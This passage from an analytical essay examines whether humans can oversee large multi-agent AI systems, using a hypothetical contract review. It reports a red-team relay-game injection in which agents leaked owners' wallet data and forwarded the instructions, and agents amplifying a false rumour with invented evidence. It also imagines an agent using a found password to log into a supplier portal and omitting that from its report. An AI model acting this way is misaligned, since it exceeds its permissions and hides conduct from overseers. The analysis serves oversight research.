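Now suppose that the agent had mentioned the fuel clause. Three summaries would still stand between its report and the manager. If a detail survives each summary with probability $s$, and the losses are independent, it survives $m$ summaries with probability $s^m$. For $s = 0.8$ and three summaries,

$$0.8^3 = 0.512,$$

so the detail reaches her about 51% of the time. With five summaries the figure falls to 33%. To get 90% of such details through three summaries, each summary would have to keep about 97% of them.

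The 0.8 is only an illustration, and the losses are probably not independent, because the same model writes every summary. At the other extreme, the model might always keep the same 80% of details. Then 80% would reach the manager at any depth, instead of 51%, but the missing details would be the same kinds every time. A model that treats fuel surcharges as routine would drop them from its summaries of all hundred freight contracts, and the manager would never see the one mention that might have made her ask about the rest.

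### Where failures start

The best-known count of how often handovers cause failures in practice does not fit this section's premise well. It comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which studied seven popular systems in which several agents work on coding, mathematics and general tasks. Experts read 150 records closely and sorted the failures into 14 types, with an agreement score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A language model then applied the types on a larger scale, and the full dataset has 1,642 records.

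Faults in the system's design, such as agents that disobey the task specification, made up 44.2% of the failures. Misalignment between agents, such as ignoring another agent's input or failing to ask for clarification, made up 32.3%, and poor checking of results made up the remaining 23.5%. Agents withheld information that another agent needed in less than 1% of the failures, which suggests that lost information is not the main reason groups of agents fail.

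The count does not settle the matter, though. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* points out that the systems behind the count share an orchestrator and a workspace, so their agents depend less on one another's reports than agents in a deep tree do. Cemri and colleagues also counted reasons for failing at a task. The agent on contract 612 withheld nothing that another agent asked for, and the review finished normally. The count does not measure whether a person could have learned what happened from the final report.

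Some of the other failures could also hide a loss. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that produced a confident probability because the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Under Cemri and colleagues' categories, this is a failure of checking, but the chain also turned a weak finding into a firm one, and a reader of the last report would have seen no sign of the change.

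*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) examines handovers more directly. A planner proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor sees that proposal and gives its own answer, and a critic reviews the result. Barrak built eight such pipelines from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models and tested them on 127 programming, 283 logic and 263 standardised exam questions. Because every answer is a single letter, a program can compare each agent's answer with the correct one and record whether the agent repaired an earlier error or introduced a new one.

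The form of the handover made a large difference. Barrak compared simple pipelines with ones in which the software validated each agent's output and passed it on in a fixed format. These changes raised accuracy in 17 of the 24 combinations of pipeline and test, in one case from 61.4% to 97.6%, and lowered it in five, by at most 2.3 points. These pipelines cost about two to three times as much to run as a single model. So part of what goes wrong at handovers is ordinary bad engineering, which can be fixed by spending more.

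Later agents corrected few answers, with repair rates from 1.3% to 10% depending on the model and its role. Barrak's definition does not specify whether these are shares of all answers or only of the wrong ones. If they are shares of all answers, they include many that needed no repair. But the executor and the critic missed many errors even though both saw the original question and so did not depend only on what the previous agent passed on, as the orchestrator in the contract review does.

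Barrak traces most of the lasting errors to the planner. Some of that result comes from his scoring rule. When all three agents get a question wrong, the error counts against the planner, which answered first.

### Tracing a failure to one step

Poor reports would matter less if somebody could find the cause of a failure from the full record. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can do this. Its dataset, Who&When, has 184 records of failed attempts by 127 systems to answer real-world questions, many of which require searching the web. All but one of the systems are teams that an algorithm assembled for a single question, and their records have at most ten steps. The other is Magentic-One, the five-agent system that needed 90 messages to name two cities. Its records have up to 130 steps.

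For each record, the task is to name the agent and the step responsible. The dataset defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If $Z(\tau) = 1$ means that run $\tau$ failed, and $\tau^{(i,t)}$ is the same run with agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$ put right and everything afterwards adjusted, the decisive error is the earliest pair $(i,t)$ for which

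$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0.$$

Three experts judged what would have happened if the mistake had been corrected, but nobody reran the systems to check. The experts needed about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per record. Each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them with the others. The "right answers" in these tests are therefore partly a matter of opinion, even though the experts had the complete record and already knew the run had failed.

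OpenAI's GPT-4o identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time when it received the whole record at once, which was the best method for that task. Its best score for identifying the responsible step was 14.2%, when it went through the record one step at a time. On the longest records, from 93 to 130 steps, accuracy on the step fell to nearly zero.

Results have improved much since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to graph which steps relied on which earlier ones. The model then marks suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and what it affected, and picks the step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

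One example shows how a handover can hide an error. A team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten rankings. At step 12, the browsing agent retrieved a table with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. At step 16, another agent compared the rankings but replaced that film with the one just below it. The final answer, at step 19, was five instead of six. Anyone reading only that step would see a plausible number. DeFA traced the answer back through step 16 to the table and correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

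*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on the same problem without any such machinery.

| Source | Method and records | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o, best method for each score, Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
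| Zheng and colleagues | Five 2026 models, short records (9 steps on average) | 57–67% | 43–52% |
| Zheng and colleagues | The same models, long records (29 steps on average) | 57–82% | 25–39% |
| Deng and colleagues | DeFA with the model GLM-5.2, Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | The same, text records from Who&When Pro | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Zheng and colleagues' percentages for long records are consistent with a test on only 28 records, so one record would change them by almost four points. Newer models also account for part of the progress. When Deng and colleagues used GLM-5.2 with the three methods from 2025, it found the right step in 18% to 32% of the Who&When records, and the strongest rival method in their comparison reached 43.5%.

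The 80.3% on Who&When Pro needs some caution because the benchmark includes errors that its makers deliberately inserted into runs, and these may stand out more than natural ones. *BLADE* (2026), another study, reports that some of the benchmark's background data reveals where the errors are, and excludes that data from its tests. The 52.7% on the original records is probably the better guide to ordinary failures.

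Models may be able to do better than their answers suggest. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small open models as they read the records. With one of these models, the classifier picked the right step in 48% of short records, while the model's own answers were right at most 14% of the time. They also cite TraceElephant, a benchmark on which access to complete records substantially improved accuracy. If that result holds, some of the difficulty comes from information missing from the records, and more complete records should reduce it.

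None of this work starts from the manager's position. Every record in Who&When comes from a run already known to have failed, whereas she may not know whether a run failed. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for groups of agents, found that wrong runs often finish without any error signal. Even when three AI judges were given the final response and the correct answer, they sometimes disagreed about the type of failure. The manager has no correct answers to compare with, and she has over a thousand transcripts to review, whereas Who&When has one record per failure.

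Asking the agents who was responsible is a poor shortcut, at least on the evidence of one study. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) found, in a two-player game with one model, that the agents' judgements of responsibility had little connection with how they adjusted to each other.

Attribution is more useful for finding patterns than for explaining a single failure. GPT-4o's individual answers were unreliable, but added up over all the Magentic-One records, they correctly showed that the web-browsing agent made decisive errors most often. An engineer can use that result to decide which agent to improve, but it would not help someone who has to explain what happened to one contract.

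### When a summary is enough

One objection is that every organisation relies on summaries, yet nobody concludes that large firms are beyond human oversight. Summarising can also improve the work. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Lan and colleagues' starting model scored 43.4 without any context management and 68.1 after they trained it to delegate and rely on reports. Some of that gain comes from the extra training, but a main agent with its context full of raw web pages would hardly have done better.

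Human organisations have other ways to learn what a report left out. A clerk may remember the omission a month later, or mention it over lunch to somebody who sees why it matters. It may also come out through a customer complaint or an audit. This is often how bad news gets past a manager who prefers not to pass it on. A sub-agent's context closes when it reports, so it cannot bring up an omission later. If the company kept the transcript, a fresh copy of the model can read it and answer questions, but only if somebody thinks to ask.

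Clerks also usually know roughly what would alarm their employer, even without a written brief. An agent can make good guesses about this too. If the brief had mentioned last year's trouble with the haulier, the agent would very likely have reported the fuel clause.

Whether a summary is enough depends mostly on what the person needs to check. It is enough when she can test the result by itself, as a mathematician can test a proof. The film count is one such result, because anyone with the two rankings can recount the films. A lossy report on such a result wastes some of her time at worst, because she can check the facts herself.

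Checking the result is not enough when the harm comes from how the agents got it. Suppose the manager also asks for each haulier's current surcharge. Most agents find the rates on public pages, but one finds a password in the contract folder, logs in to a haulier's customer portal and copies the rate from there. The number in her table is correct, and checking it against the haulier's next invoice would confirm it. The login could get her company into trouble, but it is recorded in one agent's transcript, and no agent had any reason to report it to her because she had asked about rates.

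Conversely, a correct result can hide a method that will fail next time, as when the agent used one fruit fly to represent the whole group.

The manager could get more of this into the reports by requiring every agent to list the accounts it logged in to and the messages it sent, and having the software copy those lists upwards unchanged so that no agent can summarise them. Anything on a list would then have a close to 1 chance of surviving each handover, provided that the software fills in the list from its own record of the agents' actions. An agent that has to describe its own conduct may leave out the login for the same reason it left out the fuel clause. Even if the lists are complete, the manager has to decide beforehand which actions belong on them, and she then has 1,111 lists to read.

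## Why the parts do not tell you what the whole will do

Even if the purchasing manager obtained and read full records from all 1,111 agents and found each agent's conduct reasonable, she could still be wrong about the review as a whole. The agents might together have overloaded a website that each used at a reasonable rate, or copied one another's reading of a clause until it became a rule that nobody had chosen. The third premise is that nobody can infer the behaviour of the whole from the behaviour of the parts. Experiments support it mainly for agents that can message one another freely. The theoretical arguments for it are well known, but most prove less than people think.

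### How many agents can affect one another

In a tree, every agent except the orchestrator has exactly one parent, so 1,111 agents have 1,110 links, and no agent deals directly with more than eleven others. If every agent can message every other, the number of pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} = \frac{1{,}111 \times 1{,}110}{2} = 616{,}605,$$

or over 555 times as many. One more level of sub-agents would multiply the links in the tree by about ten and the pairs in the open group by about a hundred.

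Most of those pairs may never communicate, but an overseer cannot tell beforehand which ones will. The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem formed about 50 million pairs. Even if that group had sent all 2.7 million messages, and each message had passed between a different pair, about 95% of the pairs would have had no contact.

A tree can also have connections that its diagram leaves out. *AI & Humans* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) describes a research product that Anthropic built as a lead agent with sub-agents. The sub-agents could write their results to a shared file system so that the lead agent did not have to read everything. Agents that read and write the same files can influence each other without sending each other messages. If the agent on contract 612 wrote in a shared file that fuel surcharges are standard, the agent on contract 613 might well follow it, and so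 might the other 98 in freight.

### Errors that add up and errors that spread

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) calls a behaviour emergent if a group of interacting parts shows it and no part shows it alone. A termite colony, for example, can build a mound that no single termite could. The definition excludes effects that merely add up, which matters here because a thousand agents can produce a surprisingly large total without interacting.

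Suppose that each of $n$ agents makes an error with probability $p$, independently of the others, and that the job fails if even one error reaches the final result. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) compares the group's chance of failure with that of one agent:

$$A = \frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p} \le n.$$

If each of the 1,000 contract agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misreading its contract, the review has a 63% chance of containing at least one misreading. If the agents above them catch 80% of the errors, the chance that at least one remains falls to 18%. The contract agents cannot correct each other, because no two of them read the same contract. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) contrasts this with a noisy circuit, where several copies do the same job and can make up for one another's errors.

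The manager can calculate the 63% from the error rate of a single agent, so none of this is emergent. If agents are independent, the third premise is therefore false for this kind of failure. But copies of the same model probably share many faults, and agents that read each other's work also pass on mistakes.

Hammond and colleagues ran a small experiment on the second problem. GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone, and answered ten factual questions about each article after every rewrite. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite lost only about 6% of the answers that were still correct, so someone checking any single rewrite might have found it acceptable. GPT-3.5 is an old model and humorous rewrites are likely to distort facts, so the rate doesn't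 carry over to current agents.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams under much tighter control. The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team, with the same tools, prompts and computing budget. There were 260 combinations in all. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and the software joined their outputs without comparing them. A centralised team had an orchestrator that checked the work, the agents in a decentralised team debated with each other, and a hybrid team had both an orchestrator and debate.

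| Arrangement | Average success | Failures relative to one agent | "Error amplification" in the transcripts | Coordination failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 | none |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 | 0% |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 | 3.2% |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 | 1.8% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 | 12.4% |

Kim and colleagues estimated the figure of 17.2 from the tokens in the transcripts, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. It cannot mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often as one agent, because one agent already failed on 53% of the tasks, and a team that failed on all of them would have failed only 1.9 times as often. For the failures themselves, they give a ratio of about 1.1 to 1.3, and the average success rates in the table imply one between 0.98 and 1.18. Once they allowed for their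 other measures, error amplification did not significantly predict success.

Errors were amplified most in teams whose agents never communicated, so these results don't show that interaction makes errors worse. Checks by an orchestrator or other agents removed some errors. Centralised teams, for instance, contradicted themselves at a rate of 9.1%, compared with 12.3% to 18.7% for single agents. But communication also introduced failures that a single agent cannot have, such as misreading another agent's message or doing conflicting work. These were most common in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules.

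Whether a team helped depended heavily on the task. A centralised team raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1% in financial analysis, but lowered it from 56.8% to 28.2% in planning tasks based on the game Minecraft. A single agent could make an object in three steps by looking up the recipe, laying out the materials and crafting it. The centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the object, although only the crafting was necessary.

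But the results followed a pattern, with teams tending to help when a single agent succeeded less than about 45% of the time and to do harm when it succeeded more often. Kim and colleagues' statistical model picked the best arrangement for 87% of the cases not used to build it, compared with 20% by chance. It predicted actual success rates less well, explaining about 37% of the variation. A much simpler version that used only the AI model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%.

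An engineer can therefore partly predict a team's score from how well one agent does, which counts against the third premise. The evidence comes from teams of at most nine agents running 2025 models, and it covers only scores. An overseer could not infer from a high score how a team might behave when something unexpected happens.

### Loops and rules that nobody set

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a more direct test of unexpected behaviour, in which Microsoft staff attacked a network of over 100 agents on an internal platform. Each agent acted for a person, and the agents ran on models from GPT-4o to variants of GPT-5. A timer woke each agent every few minutes. The agents could post on a forum, vote, send private messages, trade goods and pay each other, and by the time of the tests they had built up weeks of history and reputations.

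In one test, the attacker sent one agent a single message, presented as a relay game, with instructions to fetch its owner's private wallet data, send the data back, choose another agent and forward the instructions. All six agents in the test group complied. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for over twelve minutes, until the agents reached their limits on actions. By then it had used more than 100 model calls, all charged to the victims' owners.

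A short calculation shows why such a loop is hard to foresee from tests of one agent. If each agent that complies forwards the message to $k$ others, and each of those complies with probability $q$, then one infected agent infects on average

$$R = kq$$

more. In Microsoft's test $k$ was 1 and every agent complied, so $R = 1$ and the message neither died out nor multiplied. Now suppose the instructions had been to forward it to two agents. If agents comply 45% of the time, $R = 0.9$ and an outbreak in a large network reaches ten agents on average before it stops. If they comply 55% of the time, $R = 1.1$ and the outbreak can keep growing until it runs out of new agents. Someone who tested the two kinds of agent separately would find them rather similar.

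Microsoft Research concludes that testing agents in isolation could not have reproduced any of its attacks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that single-agent tests cannot predict cascading failures, leaks and collusion between agents. This seems too strong for the relay game. A tester who sent the same message to one agent would have learned that it hands over wallet data and forwards instructions. The tester could then have worked out the rest from the formula, so the difficulty is in thinking of the test.

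The network's reaction to a false rumour would have been much harder to predict from the individual agents. The attacker got one agent, which the report calls Bob, to post that another agent was behaving suspiciously, and then nudged a few others to upvote and comment. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, 108 of them from Bob. Votes made the post more visible, more agents commented, some of them invented supporting evidence, and that evidence brought more votes. An agent that called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" received more downvotes than upvotes. Bob's owner had neither written nor approved the post.

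The network also developed a defence that nobody had planned. One agent, whose instructions contained only a general line about protecting private data, began to post warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the top posts, and other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. Emergent behaviour can evidently make a network safer, but the agents' owners could not have relied on this unplanned defence beforehand and might not have known it existed.

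These are case studies of deliberate attacks, and Microsoft does not report how often similar events occur without an attacker. Better models may also resist such attacks. In an earlier test in a simulated marketplace, Microsoft Research found that smaller models such as GPT-4o were highly vulnerable to malicious instructions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune. According to the formula, a lower $q$ can stop an outbreak.

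A group of agents can fail without an attacker or any messages between its members if they share a limited resource. Suppose the hundred freight agents all look up rates on the same freight exchange, which blocks any company that sends more than 60 requests a minute. Each agent sends one request, gets an error and tries again, as a sensible agent would. The retries keep the company blocked, so its own dispatchers cannot book lorries that afternoon. An agent working alone would have got its answer at the first attempt. A limit on how many agents run at once, such as Claude Code's, might prevent this if each agent sends only one or two requests a minute.

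Hammond and colleagues sort failures between agents by the agents' goals. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals, and collusion is cooperation where people want competition, as when the pricing agents of two shops keep prices high. They also list seven factors that can lead to these failures:

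- information asymmetries, where some agents know what others do not;
- network effects, where small changes to agents or their connections greatly change the group;
- selection pressures, which favour agents with unwanted traits;
- destabilising dynamics, where agents keep adapting to each other;
- difficulties with commitment and trust;
- emergent agency, where a group acquires goals or abilities of its own;
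- new weaknesses in security.

Much of the list concerns agents that belong to different people, but all the agents in the contract review work for the same manager, so conflict is less likely there. The blocked freight exchange is a case of miscoordination. *Institutional AI* (2026), in a summary of related work, notes that agents can coordinate or fail together even when each one follows its own rules. A manager who checks only whether each agent obeyed its brief would miss this.

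### Systems that divide into parts

The oldest theoretical argument, and the most useful to an overseer, comes from Herbert Simon. He defined a complex system as one with many parts that interact in a way that is not simple. He held that the whole is then more than the sum of its parts only in a practical sense, because even someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction will find it hard to work out what the whole does. On this view, an agent system could be predictable in principle even if its manager could not predict it.

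But Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, also explained why people understand so many complex systems. Most of those they meet are nearly decomposable, meaning that parts interact much more strongly, or more often, within subsystems than between them. Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity* recounts his example of a well-insulated building, where the cubicles within one room soon reach about the same temperature but heat passes only slowly between rooms. After a while, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the building will cool.

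In symbols, let $x_t$ list the state of every part at time $t$, and let

$$x_{t+1} = (D + \varepsilon C)\,x_t.$$

The matrix $D$ contains only influences within subsystems, $C$ contains those between them, and $\varepsilon$ is small. In the short run an observer can ignore $\varepsilon C$ and study each subsystem separately. In the long run the subsystems affect each other, but only through a summary of each, such as a room's average temperature.

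The contract review looks nearly decomposable, because the freight agents and the packaging agents affect each other only through the orchestrator. The manager can therefore study freight alone. According to the reading notes on *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962), describing such systems as hierarchies loses little. The notes also include Simon's warning that complex systems without a hierarchy may largely escape our understanding, because analysing them would take more memory and calculation than people have. His theory therefore supports the third premise for a large group in which any member can message any other, but counts against it for a well-divided tree.

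OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem is an intermediate case, because its agents messaged others in their own group. An observer might therefore study one group at a time, but the group that found the proof was enormous.

The comparison with rooms is also imperfect because a small flow of heat has a small effect, while one short message can change everything an agent does next. Two groups of agents that exchange a single sentence a day could still sharply change each other's behavior if the sentence contains a password or an instruction to forward itself. Subsystems therefore stay largely independent only if their contact is rare and limited to messages that can carry little information, such as a number or a choice from a fixed list.

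*Simon on complexity* (2013) raises a broader objection. Later theorists of complex adaptive systems study parts that keep adjusting to one another, and Simon did not take up their assumptions, even in the 1996 edition of his book. The agents that learned to refuse attacks after reading a manifesto resemble these systems more than rooms in a building. Companies may avoid some of the problem by choosing tasks that divide well. Schneier and Sanders report that Anthropic found multi-agent systems not yet suited to work with many dependencies between agents, and concentrated on research, where sub-agents can search separately.

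### How much variety an overseer needs

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, gave a limit on control in his 1956 textbook, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. Let $V_D$ be the number of different disturbances that can hit a system, $V_R$ the number of different responses open to whoever controls it, and $V_O$ the number of different outcomes that remain. If no response turns two different disturbances into the same outcome, then

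$$V_O \ge \frac{V_D}{V_R}.$$

The law of requisite variety limits how well a manager can control her agents. If the agents can go wrong in 1,000 ways and she has ten possible responses, at least 100 different outcomes remain, although she wants only one. She needs more responses to get below 100. The argument against human oversight is that a thousand agents can behave in vastly more ways than any person can respond, so she cannot control them.

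The mathematics is correct, but its condition often doesn't hold. If the manager blocks all outgoing mail, every unwanted message has the same outcome, so she doesn't need a different response to every way an agent could insult a haulier. She needs only enough responses to separate the outcomes she cares about from the rest, and if she cares about only two kinds, a single well-chosen block may be enough.

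Instead of increasing $V_R$, she can reduce $V_D$ by removing tools the agents do not need. An agent that can only read contracts and fill in a row has few ways to do damage. But removing tools can also make an agent less useful, since without a browser it cannot look up current surcharges. This answer to Ashby also depends on whether she has thought of the outcomes that matter. The agent that logged in to a haulier's portal used a browser she had given it for a good reason.

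### Accidents without a single cause

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow asked why disasters keep happening in systems full of safety devices. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The operators were misled about the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling. Each failure was minor and understandable, but together they melted part of the reactor's core.

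Perrow's argument runs as follows.

1. In some systems the parts interact in so many unplanned ways that small failures will combine as nobody expected. He called this interactive complexity.
2. In some systems one step follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that a failure spreads before anyone can work out what is happening. He called this tight coupling.
3. Complex interactions call for staff on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling calls for strict central control, and an organisation cannot fully provide both.
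4. A system with both properties will therefore have serious accidents sooner or later, however careful its staff are. Extra safety devices may even add new interactions.

A group of agents that exchanges eight or nine messages a second and can act on them without asking anyone seems to have both properties. The contract review has far less of either, because its reports move in one direction and can wait until Monday without harm.

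Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, disputed the conclusion. They studied aircraft carriers and other hazardous operations that had run for years with very few serious accidents. They credited constant training, overlapping checks and a rule that even junior crew can stop a landing. Other critics object that Perrow gave no clear way to measure complexity or coupling, so it is easy to classify a system only after it has failed. Perrow's defenders can answer that a good record so far does not rule out a rare disaster.

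Agents are easier to oversee than a reactor in one respect, because a company can pause them or hold every outgoing message for an hour, while operators cannot pause the heat from a reactor's core. Financial markets already use such pauses. Hammond and colleagues point to the crash of 2010, in which a temporary halt interrupted trading, and suggest forced pauses for groups of agents. Tight coupling is therefore partly a choice, although a company that bought agents for their speed may not want to slow them down. Pauses do little about interactive complexity, since somebody still has to use the pause to work out what happened.

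### What computer science cannot decide

Some writers argue that nobody could ever predict such systems, however much time they had. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No single method can correctly sort all programs by such a property.

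*Superintelligence cannot be contained*, by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues (2016; published in a journal in 2021), applies this to harm using a proof by contradiction.

1. Suppose that a program $\text{Harm}(R, D)$ could always determine whether running any program $R$ on any data $D$ will harm people.
2. Take any program $T$ and input $I$. Write a new program that first runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation and then, if $T$ stops, does something harmful.
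3. The new program harms people exactly when $T$ stops, so applying $\text{Harm}$ to it would reveal whether $T$ stops.
4. No program can reveal this for every $T$ and $I$, so $\text{Harm}$ cannot exist.

The proof is correct, but it concerns a method that would have to work on every possible program, including ones written to defeat it. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who doubts that people can control advanced AI, notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs". An overseer has to judge one system, and its builders can design it to be checkable. For example, anyone can see that a program with no means of sending messages will not send one. Engineers have proved far more about particular programs, including the operating-system kernel seL4.

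The halting problem hardly arises for real agents, because the software stops them after a fixed number of steps. When a system's inputs and running time are limited, its behaviour can in principle be decided by trying every case, but in practice there are too many cases to try. A context window of 272,000 tokens, with 100,000 possible tokens at each position, can hold $10^{1{,}360{,}000}$ different texts. This difficulty comes from size and does not depend on Turing's theorem. It also applies to a single agent as much as to a thousand, so undecidability gives no special reason to think that the whole is harder to predict than the parts.

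Yampolskiy (2023), in *Unmonitorability of Artificial Intelligence*, does argue from interaction. He defines monitoring as a function

$$M(A): I \to P(U),$$

which for every possible input in $I$ gives the set of advanced capabilities, out of all those in $U$, that system $A$ might show. He argues that nobody can compute this accurately for advanced AI. People react too slowly, the systems are too complicated, and components that are safe separately can have unforeseen effects together. Yampolskiy also cites work by van Leeuwen and Wiedermann on whether an observer can always tell from a robot's program that it will obey given rules in any interaction with other robots. They found that the observer cannot.

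This is a far more demanding standard than noticing and correcting what goes wrong. Yampolskiy concludes in his abstract that people cannot reliably foresee some capabilities, though he allows that they can predict general trends and possibly particular abilities. Even if all of that is true, an overseer could still catch most errors in time. Yampolskiy's claim about safe components bears most on the third premise, but the evidence for it comes from experiments like Microsoft's, which showed only that some groups surprise their owners.

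### Agents made of agents

A group that behaves unlike its members may be easier to predict if it is treated as a single agent. People do this when they say that a company wants to enter a market, whatever its clerks want. Hammond and colleagues treat a group as having a goal whenever this helps to predict its behaviour. They also suggest that narrow tools for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and making chemicals could together design dangerous compounds that none could design alone. They acknowledge that the discussion is speculative, since emergent goals and abilities are hard to identify even in theory.

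Jan Kulveit of Charles University in Prague, one of Hammond's co-authors, calls such arrangements hierarchical agency. He means systems with at least two levels, a "superagent" and the sub-agents that make it up, where it is useful to treat both levels as agents. In *Hierarchical agency*, he argues that AI safety research lacks good mathematics for describing them. Game theory, for example, can describe how agents with given goals will act towards each other, but it doesn't offer a general way to derive the goals of the group they form, or to tell whether a well-behaved group will stay that way when its members start groups of their own.

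The lack of a theory is weaker evidence than an impossibility proof, because someone may still develop one. It is also unclear how much an overseer needs such a theory. Economists have no single formula for a firm made of departments made of people, and auditors manage with a collection of partial methods. It may also be wrong to treat the contract review as an agent. If a hundred freight agents each ignore fuel surcharges, the review has in effect adopted a policy of ignoring them, but that policy is only the sum of a hundred similar decisions, and the manager can find it by checking a few of them.

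Without a theory, people can still run the whole system and see what it does. Kim and colleagues learned about teams this way, and the manager could test her review on fifty contracts she has already read. She might well discover how the system treats fuel clauses. But a trial is a reliable guide only if it reproduces the conditions that matter. Microsoft's agents had weeks of shared history, which a fresh test network would lack, and a recursive system may build a different tree on every run. Hammond and colleagues describe the same tension in computer simulations of agent networks, which must be faithful enough to predict anything and simple enough to analyse. In the manager's trial, fifty agents making one request each would stay under the freight exchange's limit of 60 a minute, so she would not find out about the retries until her dispatchers could not book a lorry.

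## What training on most public text does to predictability

A trial run on fifty contracts would show the purchasing manager how her agents handle those fifty. To predict how they will handle a clause that appears in none of them, she needs to know something about the model all the agents run on. She could study the text it was trained on, but according to the fourth premise, nobody can infer the behaviour of each part from its training. The premise is mostly right, although one popular reason for it, that models have absorbed all human digital content, is false.

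### How much text goes into a model

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated how much public text exists. Their estimates, updated to 2024, are about 510 trillion tokens for the pages that search engines index and about 3,100 trillion for all the text people have put online.

The largest training sets that developers have disclosed are much smaller. The Decoder reports 33 trillion tokens for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model released in April 2026. A tracker kept by the researcher Tramel lists 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3. Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* reports 40 trillion for the model of that name, but this includes other media as well as text. The technical report *Motif 3* (2026) gives a smaller figure, 12.5 trillion, for the model of the same name.

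| What | Trillion tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All text online | 3,100 (95% range 1,900–5,200) | Villalobos and colleagues |
| Text on the indexed web | 510 (130–2,100) | Villalobos and colleagues |
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 (100–260) | Villalobos and colleagues |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40 | Meta |
| Qwen3 | 36 | Tramel |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 33 | The Decoder |
| Motif 3 | 12.5 | *Motif 3* |

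DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens may well be "a large share of the usable public text", even though they equal only about 6% of the text on the indexed web and 1% of all text online. Most of the web is poor training material. Villalobos and colleagues think that developers can use only 10% to 40% of the indexed web without making the model noticeably worse, which would leave 51 to 204 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's set is between a sixth and two thirds of that.

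Training sets largely lack private email, company files and video. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's video is equivalent to 1,350 trillion tokens. The manager's own contracts are probably missing too, so the model has to judge them based on published contracts. Some training sets do include data from outside the open web. Llama 4 Scout's includes people's conversations with Meta's AI assistant. Many also contain synthetic data, meaning text that other models wrote, such as the question-and-answer pairs in Motif 3's set.

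In 2024 the largest training sets held around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. At that rate the largest would now hold nearly 60 trillion, and developers would use up the usable stock of text in about 2028. None of the sets in the table is that large, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the size of theirs.

Even the smaller sets are far too large to read. At the reading speed assumed for transcripts, one person would need about 375,000 working years to read 15 trillion tokens. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes using roughly that many text and image tokens just to extend an earlier model.

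### What developers disclose

A sufficiently detailed description of the training data might substitute for the data itself. In its V4 documentation, DeepSeek (2026) names two kinds of source for the first stage of training, "public data" and "licensed data", but lists no datasets. It also acknowledges that the data is so vast that some personal information may have passed its filters, which suggests that DeepSeek does not know everything in the set either. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, part of an index that grades AI companies on disclosure, gives Meta a zero on whether it names its main public datasets.

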